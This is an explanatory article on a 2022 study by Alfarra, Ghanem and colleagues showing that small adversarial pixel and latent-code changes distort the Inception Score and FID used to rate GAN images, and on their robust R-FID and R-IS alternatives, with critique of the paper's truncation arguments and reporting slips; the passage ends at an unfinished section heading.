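# Bernard Ghanem and co-authors on the robustness of quality measures for GANs

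## How the Inception Score and FID turn images into a number

The Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) are the two standard automatic measures of image generators. *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) showed that changes too small to see can make the scores of real photographs much worse, and that images resembling random noise can score well. It proposed computing the same scores with a network trained to resist these small changes.

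The paper's six authors are Motasem Alfarra, Juan C. Pérez, Anna Frühstück, Philip Torr, Peter Wonka and Bernard Ghanem. Torr was at the University of Oxford and the other five were at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia. They published the paper at the European Conference on Computer Vision. Ghanem is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at KAUST, where he runs the Image and Video Understanding Lab and chairs the Center of Excellence for Generative AI. He is listed last, as senior researchers in this field usually are.

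The subject suited Ghanem's lab. His KAUST profile page, *Bernard Ghanem*, lists the robustness of neural networks among his interests, along with video understanding and 3D vision, and Alfarra earned a doctorate under him. Robustness research mostly tests whether a classifier still gives the right answer when someone tampers with its input, and here the classifier was one that researchers use to measure the quality of GAN images.

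### Why a generator needs an automatic score

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns a vector of random numbers, called the latent code, into an image. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which introduced the method, compares the networks to counterfeiters and police who both improve until the fakes pass for genuine.

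This arrangement leaves no obvious measure of success. A discriminator's error rate depends on how good that discriminator is, so it cannot rank two generators trained against different discriminators. Some other kinds of model assign a probability to any image, so researchers can check how probable the model makes real images that were not used in training. Barratt and Sharma (2018) point out in *A Note on the Inception Score* that a GAN gives no explicit probability and only produces samples.

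In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016), Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues asked people to tell real images from generated ones. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, paid online raters were right 78.7% of the time, while the researchers themselves were right more than 95% of the time. Raters also became much harsher once they got feedback on their mistakes. Results that depend this much on the raters' motivation and training are a poor basis for comparing papers, so Salimans and colleagues proposed an automatic measure.

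### The Inception Score

Both scores use the Inception network, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The network turns an image's pixel values into 2,048 numbers, called features, which FID uses. Its final layer converts the features into 1,000 probabilities, one for each class, which the Inception Score uses. A network that turns images into features so that they can be compared is called an encoder.

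Salimans and colleagues wanted each image to contain a recognisable object, in which case the network should put most of its probability on few classes. They also wanted the images to vary, in which case the predictions, averaged over the whole set, should spread over many classes. The formula combines the two:

$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big)$$

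Here $p(y|x)$ is the list of class probabilities for one image $x$, and $p(y)$ is the average of those lists over all images. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one list of probabilities differs from another; it is zero when they are identical. $\mathbb{E}_x$ means the average over images. The exponential only makes the results easier to compare.

Suppose there are just two classes, cat and dog. If the network is certain about every image and half of them are cats, each image has the list (1, 0) or (0, 1) and the average is (½, ½). The divergence is then ln 2 for every image, and the score is 2. Other cases give less:

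| Predictions for the images | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Certain, half cats and half dogs | (½, ½) | 2 |
| 90% sure, half cats and half dogs | (½, ½) | about 1.44 |
| Undecided about every image | (½, ½) | 1 |
| Certain that every image is a cat | (1, 0) | 1 |

The last row covers a common failure of GANs, in which the generator keeps producing nearly the same picture. With 1,000 classes, the score ranges from 1 to 1,000. Salimans and colleagues advised computing it on about 50,000 images, since a small sample gives little information about variety.

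They also compared the score with human judgments. When they kept only the highest-scoring 1% of generated images, raters' accuracy at telling generated images from real ones fell from 78.7% to 71.4%. So the score does pick out more convincing images, though the effect is modest.

The Inception Score formula doesn't use real images, so a generator can score higher than the real data. Barratt and Sharma imagined data on a line, drawn in equal parts from two overlapping bell curves centred at −1 and 1. The generator with the best possible score places its points infinitely far to the left and right, where the classifier assigns each point to one curve with full confidence. That generator scores 2, while the true data score lower because they mostly lie in the middle, where the curves overlap.

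### The Fréchet Inception Distance

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced FID to bring the real images back in. They passed all the training images through the Inception network and recorded the features from its last pooling layer, just before the class probabilities. They did the same with 50,000 generated images. For each set they computed the mean of the features and their covariance, a table of how strongly each feature varies and how it varies together with every other. FID is the distance between these two summaries:

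$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_R-\mu_G\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_R+\Sigma_G-2(\Sigma_R\Sigma_G)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here, $\mu_R$ and $\Sigma_R$ are the mean and covariance for the real set, $\mu_G$ and $\Sigma_G$ are those for the generated set, and Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better, and two identical sets have an FID of 0.

Suppose there is only one feature, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for the real images, and mean 1 and standard deviation 2 for the generated ones. The first term is (0 − 1)² = 1. With one feature, the covariances are just the variances, 1 and 4, so the second term is 1 + 4 − 2√(1 × 4) = 1. The total is 2. (Strictly, this is the square of the Fréchet distance, but papers report the square as FID.) In one dimension the second term is always the squared difference between the standard deviations, so a difference in either the mean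 or the spread raises the FID.

The formula gives the exact distance between two Gaussians, which are bell curves in many dimensions. Heusel and colleagues assumed that the features follow a Gaussian because it adds the least information beyond a given mean and covariance. Real features may not follow one. Any two sets of features with the same mean and covariance have an FID of 0, even if they differ in other ways.

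Early tests supported FID. Heusel and colleagues damaged celebrity photographs in six ways, adding noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls, black and white specks, or unrelated ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily with the damage in every case, while a comparable distance they derived from the Inception Score wavered, stayed flat or even fell. They also printed generated faces at FIDs from 500 down to 3 to show the image quality at each score. FID soon became the usual measure and is still in use. *AdvFD* (2026) reports it on 50,000 samples, alongside an average over six encoders.

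### Faults known before 2022

Both scores had well-documented flaws by the time Alfarra and colleagues began their work. The most awkward for anyone reading a table of results is that the scores depend on sample size. Chong and Forsyth showed in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2020) that an FID computed from N images is, on average, too high by roughly K/N, where K differs from one generator to another. Suppose generator A has a true FID of 10 and a K of 100,000, while generator B has a true FID of 11 and a K of 25,000. At 50,000 images each, A gets 12 and B gets 11.5, so the worse generator gets the better score even though N is the same for both. Chong and Forsyth found such a reversal between two GANs of identical design that they had trained separately. Their remedy is to compute FID at several sample sizes, fit a line to the results against 1/N,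 and extend it to where 1/N reaches zero. The Inception Score has a similar bias in the other direction.

The choice of network also affects the score. Barratt and Sharma scored the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with two software versions of Inception-v3 whose accuracy on ImageNet differed by half a percentage point. The Inception Scores were 9.74 and 10.85, a difference larger than many claimed improvements. They also noted that a generator that had memorised suitable training images would score extremely well.

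Training on ImageNet also affects which features a network notices. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *An Improved Evaluation Framework for Generative Adversarial Networks*, ran 5,000 CIFAR-10 birds through Inception and found that it classified them most often as "fox squirrel". They also altered 10,000 photographs of faces in three ways. Light noise over the whole picture gave an FID of 75.9, covering seven of 64 squares gave 74.3, and swapping blocks of the face around gave 70.9. They say a human viewer would rank the three in the opposite order, with the scrambled faces worst.

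### Adversarial perturbations

These faults concern ordinary images or crude damage. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input, found by optimisation, that alters a network's output far more than its visible effect would suggest. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that, for every network and every image they tried, they could find a barely visible change that made the network misclassify the image. Other networks, including some trained on different data, often misclassified the same altered image. A large literature of attacks, defences and explanations followed, including the recent *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

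A perturbation budget, written ε, usually keeps such a change small by limiting how far any single pixel value may move. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, an ε of 0.01 allows a change of about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The budget does not restrict how many pixels change, and normally nearly all of them do.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue that tiny pixel changes can have a large effect when the direction of each change is chosen to push the network's output the same way. Much of a neural network consists of weighted sums. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If one sum covers all of them with weights of size 0.01, moving each value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the sum adds about 15 to the total. Moving each value by the same amount in a random direction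 typically changes the total by about 0.04, because the shifts mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, with a change per pixel value (ε) of 0.007, which matched the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

The Inception network in the standard scores is an ordinary classifier trained only on clean images, so it is likely to have the same weakness. The Inception Score depends directly on the class probabilities, which these attacks change. FID uses features from one layer earlier, but this gives little protection, because the final layer computes the probabilities from those features, so an attack can't change the probabilities without changing the features. Three years before FID was introduced, Goodfellow and colleagues remarked that researchers often used distance between a network's features as a proxy for visual difference,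 and that adversarial examples showed this proxy to be flawed.

Salimans and colleagues warned in 2016 that optimising the Inception Score directly would produce adversarial examples, and two years later Barratt and Sharma demonstrated it. They took images from a GAN and altered the first towards class 1, the second towards class 2, and so on through all 1,000 classes, then repeated the cycle. The images looked no more natural than before, but they scored 900.15 when the best published scores were around 10. Alfarra and colleagues claim to have made the first extensive experimental study of how small additive changes to the pixels affect both scores, but they don't claim to have been the first to notice the weakness.

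Extending the attack to FID is not straightforward, because known attacks work on one image at a time and these scores describe whole sets. Even getting every image misclassified may not change the score. If an attacker makes the network label every cat a dog and every dog a cat, with the same certainty as before, the Inception Score stays the same. FID can also stay the same when the features change. Liu and colleagues took the features of a set of handwritten digits, rescaled their two main directions of variation to the same spread, swapped them and undid the rescaling. The resulting features were quite different, but their Fréchet distance to the originals was exactly zero because the mean and covariance had not changed.

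Alfarra and colleagues altered each image separately, for example to move its features as far as possible from their original values, and relied on these changes adding up in the statistics of the set. This is simpler than optimising the score of the entire set at once, where the best change to each image depends on the changes to tens of thousands of others.

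## How small changes to images and latent codes distort the scores

Alfarra and colleagues attacked the scores by changing the pixels of images directly and by changing the latent codes from which a generator makes its images. The pixel attacks gave the clearer results. Two of the four pixel attacks make real photographs score badly, and the other two make random noise score well.

Each pixel attack modifies one image over 100 steps. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient, which shows how the network's output responds to a small change in each pixel, and shifts the pixels in the direction that moves the output toward the attacker's goal. Computing the gradient requires the Inception network's weights, which anyone can download.

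### Real photographs with bad scores

The attacks on photographs use projected gradient descent, which keeps each pixel value within ε of its original. Whenever a step moves a value outside this range, the attacker sets it back to the nearest limit.

To lower the Inception Score, Alfarra and colleagues made the network's predictions undecided. For each photograph $x_r$ they looked for the change $\delta$ that solves

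$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; -\ln p(\hat{y}\,|\,x_r+\delta)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is whichever class currently has the highest probability. The attack pushes that probability down. If another class then comes out on top, the attack pushes that one down instead, and over many steps the list of probabilities flattens out. If the lists for all images became completely flat, the score would fall to its minimum of 1.

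To raise FID, they moved each photograph's features as far as possible from where they started:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \|f(x_r) - f(x_r+\delta)\|_2$$

Here $f$ turns an image into its Inception features. The attack must start from a small random change, because with no change the distance is zero and the gradient gives no direction to follow.

Alfarra and colleagues expected this attack to work by shifting the mean, since moving all the images in a similar direction moves the mean too. It can also work by changing the covariance. If half the images moved one way and half the opposite way, the mean would stay the same, but the features would be more spread out and FID would still rise.

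They ran the attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs. In each case, they measured FID against the unaltered photographs, so it starts at 0.

| Images | CIFAR-10 IS | CIFAR-10 FID | ImageNet IS | ImageNet FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 11.54 | 0 | 250.74 | 0 |
| Photographs, ε = 0.005 | 2.62 | 142.45 | 3.08 | 3,013.33 |
| Photographs, ε = 0.01 | 2.50 | 473.19 | 2.88 | 7,929.01 |
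| Optimised noise | 94.87 | 9.94 | 136.82 | 1.05 |

Each score comes from the attack designed to distort it, so the altered ImageNet photographs with an Inception Score of 2.88 are not the ones with an FID of 7,929.

An Inception Score of 2.88 is roughly what a set of images would get if the network recognised every one with certainty but they covered only three classes. Nearly all of the fall happens at ε = 0.005, little more than one of the 255 brightness steps. The FID of 7,929 for ImageNet photographs with invisible changes is far outside the usual range. It is about a thousand times the 7.4 that Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) reported in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* for BigGAN, then the best generator of ImageNet pictures. The worst faces that Heusel and colleagues printed had an FID of 500.

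FID rose much less on CIFAR-10, likely in part because its images are smaller. They are 32 by 32 pixels, while the ImageNet images here are 224 by 224, so an attack on an ImageNet image can combine small changes to 49 times as many pixels.

These are the best-supported results in the paper. With a budget of 0.01, no pixel value changes by more than about 1% of the range from black to white, which leaves little room for the usual disagreement over whether two pictures look alike. A person would rate the altered photographs the same as the originals, yet both scores change drastically.

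### Noise with good scores

The other two attacks start from random pixels. They set no limit on how much the pixels can change, because there is no original image to preserve, but the result must still look like noise.

To raise the Inception Score, Alfarra and colleagues picked a class at random for each noise image and changed the pixels to make the network predict that class. The predictions are then both confident and varied, which produces a high score.

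The network is unsure how to classify ordinary noise. Barratt and Sharma measured the uncertainty of its predictions in bits, from 0 when it is certain of one class to about 10 when it gives all 1,000 classes equal probability. Random images averaged 6.5 bits and ImageNet photographs about 2. CIFAR-10 photographs came out at 4.7, closer to noise than to ImageNet, which helps explain why unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs score only 11.54.

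After the attack, noise at CIFAR-10 size scored 94.87, about eight times the score of the real photographs. Noise at ImageNet size scored 136.82, well below the 250.74 of real ImageNet photographs. By comparison, the best generator before BigGAN had reached only 52.5, and BigGAN scored 166.5 on smaller pictures. By score, the noise would have ranked among the leading generators of 2018, though scores from different papers are only roughly comparable.

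Barratt and Sharma had already reached a higher score, 986.10, by starting from random pixels, in addition to the 900.15 they got from altered GAN images. Their method was nearly the same, except that they took the classes in turn and moved every pixel value by a fixed amount at each step. With 50,000 images, choosing classes at random lowers the score by only about 1%, so the order of the classes can't explain the gap. The predictions for the 2022 noise must have been less confident, perhaps because plain gradient descent takes smaller steps where the gradient is small.

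The discovery that nonsense images can get a high Inception Score dates from 2018. Alfarra and colleagues added the opposite attack, which ruins the Inception Score of real photographs with tiny changes, and applied both attacks to FID. The attacks on FID matter more because FID is the usual measure.

To lower FID, they paired each noise image with one real photograph and changed the noise until its features came close to those of the photograph:

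$$x_g = \arg\min_{x} \; \|f(x) - f(x_r)\|_2$$

If every noise image has nearly the same features as its target photograph, the two sets have nearly the same mean and covariance. The FID was 9.94 for CIFAR-10 and 1.05 for ImageNet. The ImageNet score is lower than that of any generator mentioned so far, but the comparison slightly favors the noise because FID compared the noise images with the same photographs they were made to match. A generator that simply copied those photographs would score 0.

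A recent experiment reached a similar result by another route. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, optimised 512 noise images together, asking only that the mean and covariance of their features match those of ImageNet photographs. The noise got an FID of 24.7, while real photographs that Chen had held back got 58.6. (Both figures are high because FID is biased upwards on so few images.)

The two experiments expose different faults. Chen's noise works because the formula uses only the mean and covariance. A measure that uses more information can detect it. Chen's alternative, which compares how similar individual images are to one another, gave the noise a departure score of 17.2 and the held-back photographs 0.86. The noise in the 2022 paper imitates real photographs one at a time, so a better formula applied to the same features would have much less to detect. The fault there is in the encoder,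 which is why Alfarra and colleagues replaced the encoder and kept the formula.

A dishonest developer would want a small change that improves the score of generated images, and none of the four attacks provides one. Together they show that someone can deliberately produce bad scores for good images and good scores for worthless ones. They don't show how often FID is misleading on the images that generators normally produce.

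### Attacking the latent codes of generated faces

Alfarra and colleagues tried to get closer to normal use by attacking a generator, StyleGAN2, which Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*. It was trained on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 photographs of faces that Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) published with *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*. Alfarra and colleagues generated 70,000 faces for every FID they computed. They left out the Inception Score because researchers seldom use it for generators that don't produce images by class.

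StyleGAN2 starts with a latent code $z$ of 512 random numbers, which a small network converts into a second code, $w$, of the same length. The rest of the generator uses $w$ to control the style of the image at every scale, from the pose of the head to the texture of the skin. A finished face has more than three million pixel values, but an attacker who can change only the code has 512 numbers to work with and is limited to images the generator can produce.

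The attack changes each code so that the features of the generated face move away from those of a real photograph:

$$\delta_z^* = \arg\max_{\delta} \; \|f(G(z+\delta)) - f(x_r)\|_2$$

where $G$ is the generator. There is no budget. Alfarra and colleagues justified this by drawing codes from the wrong distributions, for example with an average of 7 where StyleGAN2 expects 0, and finding that the faces still looked good. But they ran that check at a truncation of α = 0.5, which pulls every code halfway to the average and would hide much of the damage. The attacks themselves used 0.7 and 1.0. They also measured the Wasserstein distance between the original and altered codes and found it small, at about 0.07, which they put down to small steps and a moderate number of them.

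| Truncation | FID before attack | FID after attack | Faces after attack, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.7 | 21.33 | 34.10 | Remarkable quality |
| α = 1.0 | 2.65 | 31.68 | Artefacts |

(Elsewhere in the paper the FID before the attack at α = 0.7 is 21.81. Alfarra and colleagues don't explain the difference, which is too small to matter.)

Ghanem and his co-authors concluded that StyleGAN2 is itself vulnerable, since small changes to its latent codes produce visibly damaged faces. They also concluded that FID is inconsistent, since it is about the same for the two attacked sets even though one looks far better.

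The caption under the sample faces contradicts these numbers. Alfarra and colleagues wrote there that FID places the damaged faces farther from FFHQ than the good ones, but the good faces have the higher FID, 34.10 against 31.68, so FID places them farther away. The mistake remains in the conference version. It looks like a slip, because the same sentence says FID reverses the true ranking, which is correct only if the good faces come out worse. Read literally, the caption would undermine their argument, which the numbers support.

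A bigger problem with the argument is that most of the 34.10 comes from truncation, since the FID at α = 0.7 was already above 21 before the attack. The attack added about 13 points at α = 0.7, where the faces still looked good, and about 29 points at α = 1.0, where it damaged them. FID therefore rose more where the damage was worse, as a useful measure should. In the pixel attacks, by contrast, the score changed even though the images looked the same.

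Changing $w$ instead of $z$ gave a weaker version of the same result. With only 20 steps, FID rose from 2.65 to 6.42 at α = 1.0, and the faces again had artefacts. Alfarra and colleagues counted this against FID too, because 6.42 is still much better than the score of the cleaner faces at α = 0.7, but this comparison again depends on truncation.

It also depends on how the faces look, and the evidence for that is thin. Alfarra and colleagues judged quality by inspecting sample pictures, with six from each set in the main text and more in an appendix, and ran no study with human raters. This hardly matters for the pixel attacks, since the budget limits the change and nobody would mistake noise for a photograph. But the claim about the generated faces is that one set of 70,000 looks better than another, and a few printed examples can't establish by how much. They also can't show whether a set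 has lost variety, because a reader needs to see many faces to notice that they are too alike.

### Whether FID is wrong to penalise truncation

Truncation replaces the code $w$ with $\alpha w + (1-\alpha)\bar{w}$, where $\bar{w}$ is the average code. At α = 0.7 each code moves 30% of the way towards the average, and at α = 0 every code produces the same face. At α = 1.3 the codes move outwards, to regions rarely sampled during StyleGAN2's training. Alfarra and colleagues measured FIDs of 21.81 at α = 0.7, 2.65 at 1.0 and 9.31 at 1.3. They considered the faces at 0.7 the cleanest of the three and concluded that FID fails to reflect visual quality.

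But FID compares sets of images, and a set of excellent faces that are too similar differs from a set of real ones. Suppose that truncation left the mean of the features unchanged and shrank their spread to 70% in every direction. The first term of FID would be 0, and the second would be

$$\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma + 0.49\,\Sigma - 2 \times 0.7\,\Sigma\big) = 0.09\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$$

which is 9% of the total variance of the real features, even if every single face were flawless. Real features don't follow the codes this neatly. In this simple model, spreading the codes 30% too far would cost exactly as much as pulling them in by 30%, whereas the measured FID is more than twice as high at 0.7 as at 1.3. A possible reason is that StyleGAN2 produces less variety than real faces have to begin with, so that narrowing it further does more harm than widening it.

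Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, measured quality and variety separately. They drew a sphere around the features of each real image, just large enough to reach its third-nearest neighbour among the real images. Precision, their measure of quality, is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these spheres. Recall, their measure of variety, is the share of real images that fall inside at least one sphere drawn the same way around the generated images. As they truncated the original StyleGAN more strongly, precision rose and recall fell, reaching zero at α = 0. One heavily truncated setup produced high-quality faces with very similar colours, poses and backgrounds, and its FID was high.

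Other measurements also show a large loss from truncation. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* puts StyleGAN2's recall at 0.49 without truncation, so the generator already misses about half of the real faces by this measure. *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"* (2023) reports an FID for StyleGAN2 of about 37 without truncation and about 81 at α = 0.5, and attributes a significant loss of diversity to truncation. Karras and colleagues already knew about the trade-off when they introduced StyleGAN in 2018. They computed every FID in that paper without truncation and used truncation only to illustrate what the generator could do.

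FID does improve when images become cleaner with little loss of variety. BigGAN has its own form of truncation, which redraws any number in the latent code that is too far from zero. Brock and colleagues found that a little of this improved FID and a lot of it made FID much worse. The Inception Score kept improving, because in a generator that makes images by class it doesn't measure variety within a class. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared several truncation methods on StyleGAN and found that pulling every code towards the average, as Alfarra and colleagues did, looked considerably worse by FID than by recall. Moving only the most extreme codes inwards gave the best results. So the 21.81 reflects a truncation method that does badly on FID, as well as a real loss of variety.

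For these reasons the truncation figures are weak evidence that FID is unreliable. They show that FID heavily penalizes a loss of variety, and someone who only wants a few good portraits may reasonably find the penalty too large. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues made the same complaint with a better example. They compared a StyleGAN setup that produced good faces of limited variety with one that produced varied faces, nearly all of them broken. The two setups had almost the same FID, but the researchers could not think of a use for which anyone would prefer the broken faces.

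Karras and colleagues showed pairs of generators with the same FID, precision and recall, in which one generator produced markedly better pictures. Variety doesn't explain this difference. The researchers suspected the encoder, because classifiers trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture while people attend mostly to shape. A picture of a badly formed cat with convincing fur can therefore have much the same features as a picture of a real cat. No one had attacked these images, so they are better evidence than the truncated faces for the wider complaint of Alfarra and colleagues that FID can miss what people see.

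## Replacing the Inception network with one trained to resist attack

Alfarra and colleagues attributed the success of the pixel attacks to the encoder, so they retrained the Inception network to resist adversarial perturbations and left both formulas unchanged. R-FID is the Fréchet distance computed from the retrained network's features, and R-IS is the Inception Score computed from its class probabilities.

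### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights until it makes few errors on the training images. Adversarial training aims for few errors on the most damaging nearby version of each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \kappa} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

Here θ are the network's weights, $y$ is the correct class of image $x$, and the loss $L$ is large when the network gives that class a low probability. The maximum inside the brackets is an attack, a search for the change δ that raises the loss most. The minimum outside adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. Training alternates between the two, so the network is repeatedly trained on new attacks designed for its current weights.

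The size of the attack, $\|\delta\|_2$, may not exceed κ. It is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so κ limits the total change to an image, whereas ε limits the change to each pixel value separately. Training with a larger κ gives a network that resists attacks better but classifies clean images less accurately. Alfarra and colleagues trained one network with κ = 64 and another with κ = 128, but didn't report either network's classification accuracy.

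They trained both from scratch on ImageNet for 90 epochs, or passes through the data, with a learning rate of 0.1 that they cut tenfold every 30 epochs. Before each training update, they attacked the images with two steps of projected gradient descent from a random start. This attack is weak compared with the 100-step attack in their tests, but each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training update.

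The paper gives no unit for κ. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, a κ of 128 would let the attacker change every value in a 224-by-224 image by a third of the full range, which would wreck most pictures. The unit is more likely one of the 255 brightness steps, so that 128 equals about 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale. Changing every pixel value by 0.01 comes to 3.9 by the same measure, so the test attacks would be nearly eight times larger than anything the network met in training. (The notes to the authors' code, *R FID Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* (2022), describe the released networks as trained with a limit on each pixel value instead. That is hard to reconcile with these numbers, since an attacker who can move every value by 128 steps can turn any picture into uniform grey.)

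A network that classifies attacked images correctly doesn't necessarily have stable features. The final layer reduces 2,048 features to 1,000 class scores, so at least 1,048 independent directions in feature space have no effect on the predictions. The training loss doesn't penalise movement along these directions, but the Fréchet distance counts it. Alfarra and colleagues expected the robust network's features to be robust too, but they needed an experiment to find out.

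### Pixel attacks on R-FID

They repeated the attack that pushes a photograph's features away from their original values, but against the retrained networks and with budgets up to three times as large.

| Photographs and network | R-FID at ε = 0.01 | R-FID at ε = 0.02 | R-FID at ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, κ = 64 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 46.4 |
| CIFAR-10, κ = 128 | 0.3 | 7.8 | 19.7 |
| ImageNet, κ = 64 | 21.0 | 293.8 | 657.9 |
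| ImageNet, κ = 128 | 4.5 | 92.1 | 264.6 |

At ε = 0.01, the same attack had raised the ordinary FID of ImageNet photographs to 7,929. Alfarra and colleagues compared that number with the 4.5 for κ = 128 and called the difference an improvement of three orders of magnitude.

The two numbers are on different scales, though. Multiplying every feature by a constant $c$ multiplies the means by $c$ and the covariances by $c^2$, so both terms of the Fréchet distance scale by $c^2$. Dividing the ordinary network's features by 42 would turn 7,929 into 4.5 without making the network any more robust. Training doesn't fix the size of either network's features, and the paper doesn't adjust for the difference.

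A fairer test is to compare the attacks with other damage on R-FID's own scale. Alfarra and colleagues measured the R-FID of ImageNet photographs after adding Gaussian noise or blur, where σ sets the strength. They also tried larger attacks. The table puts these results in order, from best score to worst, for κ = 128. (They don't state κ for the optimised noise, but 128 is likely because they used it for the other results in the same appendix.)

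| Images compared with ImageNet photographs | R-FID |
|---|---|
| Photographs attacked with ε = 0.01 | 4.5 |
| Photographs with blur, σ = 1 | 15.5 |
| Photographs with noise, σ = 0.1 | 16.7 |
| Photographs with blur, σ = 2 | 54.1 |
| Photographs with noise, σ = 0.2 | 61.3 |
| Photographs with blur, σ = 3 | 78.7 |
| Photographs with blur, σ = 4 | 89.1 |
| Photographs attacked with ε = 0.02 | 92.1 |
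| Photographs with noise, σ = 0.3 | 128.8 |
| Photographs with noise, σ = 0.4 | 198.3 |
| Photographs attacked with ε = 0.03 | 264.6 |
| Optimised noise | 340 |
| Photographs attacked with ε = 0.04 | 503.6 |
| Photographs attacked with ε = 0.08 | 960.7 |

The replacement network succeeds in the first row, where photographs with invisible changes score better than photographs with the mildest noise or blur, as they should. The low score therefore isn't just due to a difference in units. But the protection weakens quickly as ε increases. At ε = 0.03, the attacked photographs score worse than photographs with heavy noise, even though the noise typically changes a pixel value by more than ten times as much. At ε = 0.04, about ten of the 255 brightness steps, they score worse than images of pure noise.

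Part of this rise may be justified. Alfarra and colleagues showed photographs attacked at ε = 0.08 and found that the changes followed meaningful patterns in the picture, unlike the changes that fool ordinary FID. A person might notice some of these changes but would still rate a recognisable photograph above pure noise.

In the noise and blur tests, R-FID also rises steadily as images get worse. Heusel and colleagues found the same for FID in 2017, so R-FID keeps this strength. The paper gives no FID figures for the same damaged images, so it doesn't show whether R-FID improves on FID here.

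### Noise that no longer scores well

Optimised noise had an FID of 1.05, but the same procedure against the retrained network only reduced R-FID to 340. This is the clearest gain, because the optimised noise now correctly scores worse than photographs with any of the noise or blur in the table.

The attack doesn't limit how much the images can change, so more or larger steps could probably bring the score below 340. But later work on other encoders, described below, suggests that matching a robust network's features tends to produce a picture of the same subject. If that holds here, an attacker could get a good R-FID only by producing images that resemble the target photographs.

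R-IS avoids the problem of scale because class probabilities always add up to 1. Alfarra and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with κ = 128:

| Images | IS | R-IS |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 11.54 | 9.94 |
| Attacked with ε = 0.005 | 2.62 | 5.49 |
| Attacked with ε = 0.01 | 2.50 | 3.91 |
| Optimised noise | 94.87 | 1.01 |

Noise now gets almost the lowest possible score, but photographs are less well protected. At ε = 0.01, their R-IS falls by 61%, compared with 78% for the ordinary score, so an invisible change can still make a set of real photographs score poorly.

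### Generated faces

Alfarra and colleagues also applied R-FID to StyleGAN2 faces, where their case against FID had been weaker. One of their complaints was that FID gives the worst score to the cleanest faces, those with a truncation of α = 0.7. R-FID does the same, so if this is a fault in FID, the new encoder hasn't fixed it. With κ = 64, R-FID is 98.3 at α = 0.7, 90.0 at 0.9 and 88.1 at 1.0. With κ = 128, it is 119.9, 113.7 and 113.8.

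They then attacked the latent codes again, with the retrained networks in place of the ordinary one.

| Measure | Truncation | Before attack | After attack | Rise | Rise in % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | α = 0.7 | 21.33 | 34.10 | 12.8 | 60% |
| FID | α = 1.0 | 2.65 | 31.68 | 29.0 | 1,095% |
| R-FID, κ = 64 | α = 0.7 | 98.3 | 128.1 | 29.8 | 30% |
| R-FID, κ = 64 | α = 1.0 | 88.1 | 157.8 | 69.7 | 79% |
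| R-FID, κ = 128 | α = 0.7 | 119.9 | 126.6 | 6.7 | 6% |
| R-FID, κ = 128 | α = 1.0 | 113.8 | 162.8 | 49.0 | 43% |

The paper's summary of this experiment is wrong. It gives a 44% rise for R-FID at κ = 64 and α = 0.7, and a 1,000% rise for FID "under the same setup". At that setting, R-FID rises by 30% and FID by 60%. The published percentages roughly match κ = 128 and α = 1.0. The conference version contains the same sentence.

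Even with the right setting, comparing the percentage increases shows little. FID's percentage increase is huge because FID starts at 2.65, while R-FID starts above 100. R-FID rises more in absolute terms, by 49 against FID's 29, but the difference in scale makes that comparison unreliable too.

It's also unclear that a small rise in R-FID is good. Alfarra and colleagues report that attacking R-FID damages the faces dramatically in all four cases, and a useful measure should reflect that damage. When they attacked the second latent code, $w$, R-FID rose only from 113.8 to 114.3. They counted this as robustness, yet they also wrote that the faces had changed significantly for the worse.

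The table can also be read in R-FID's favour. Truncating to α = 0.7 adds about 19 points to FID, and the attack at α = 1.0 adds 29. For R-FID with κ = 128, truncation adds 6 points and the attack adds 49. R-FID therefore penalises artefacts much more heavily relative to a loss of variety than FID does, which is closer to what the authors wanted. The evidence is only suggestive, because each attack targeted its own encoder and produced different faces. Scoring the same damaged faces with both measures would have been a better test.

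### Real and generated faces far apart

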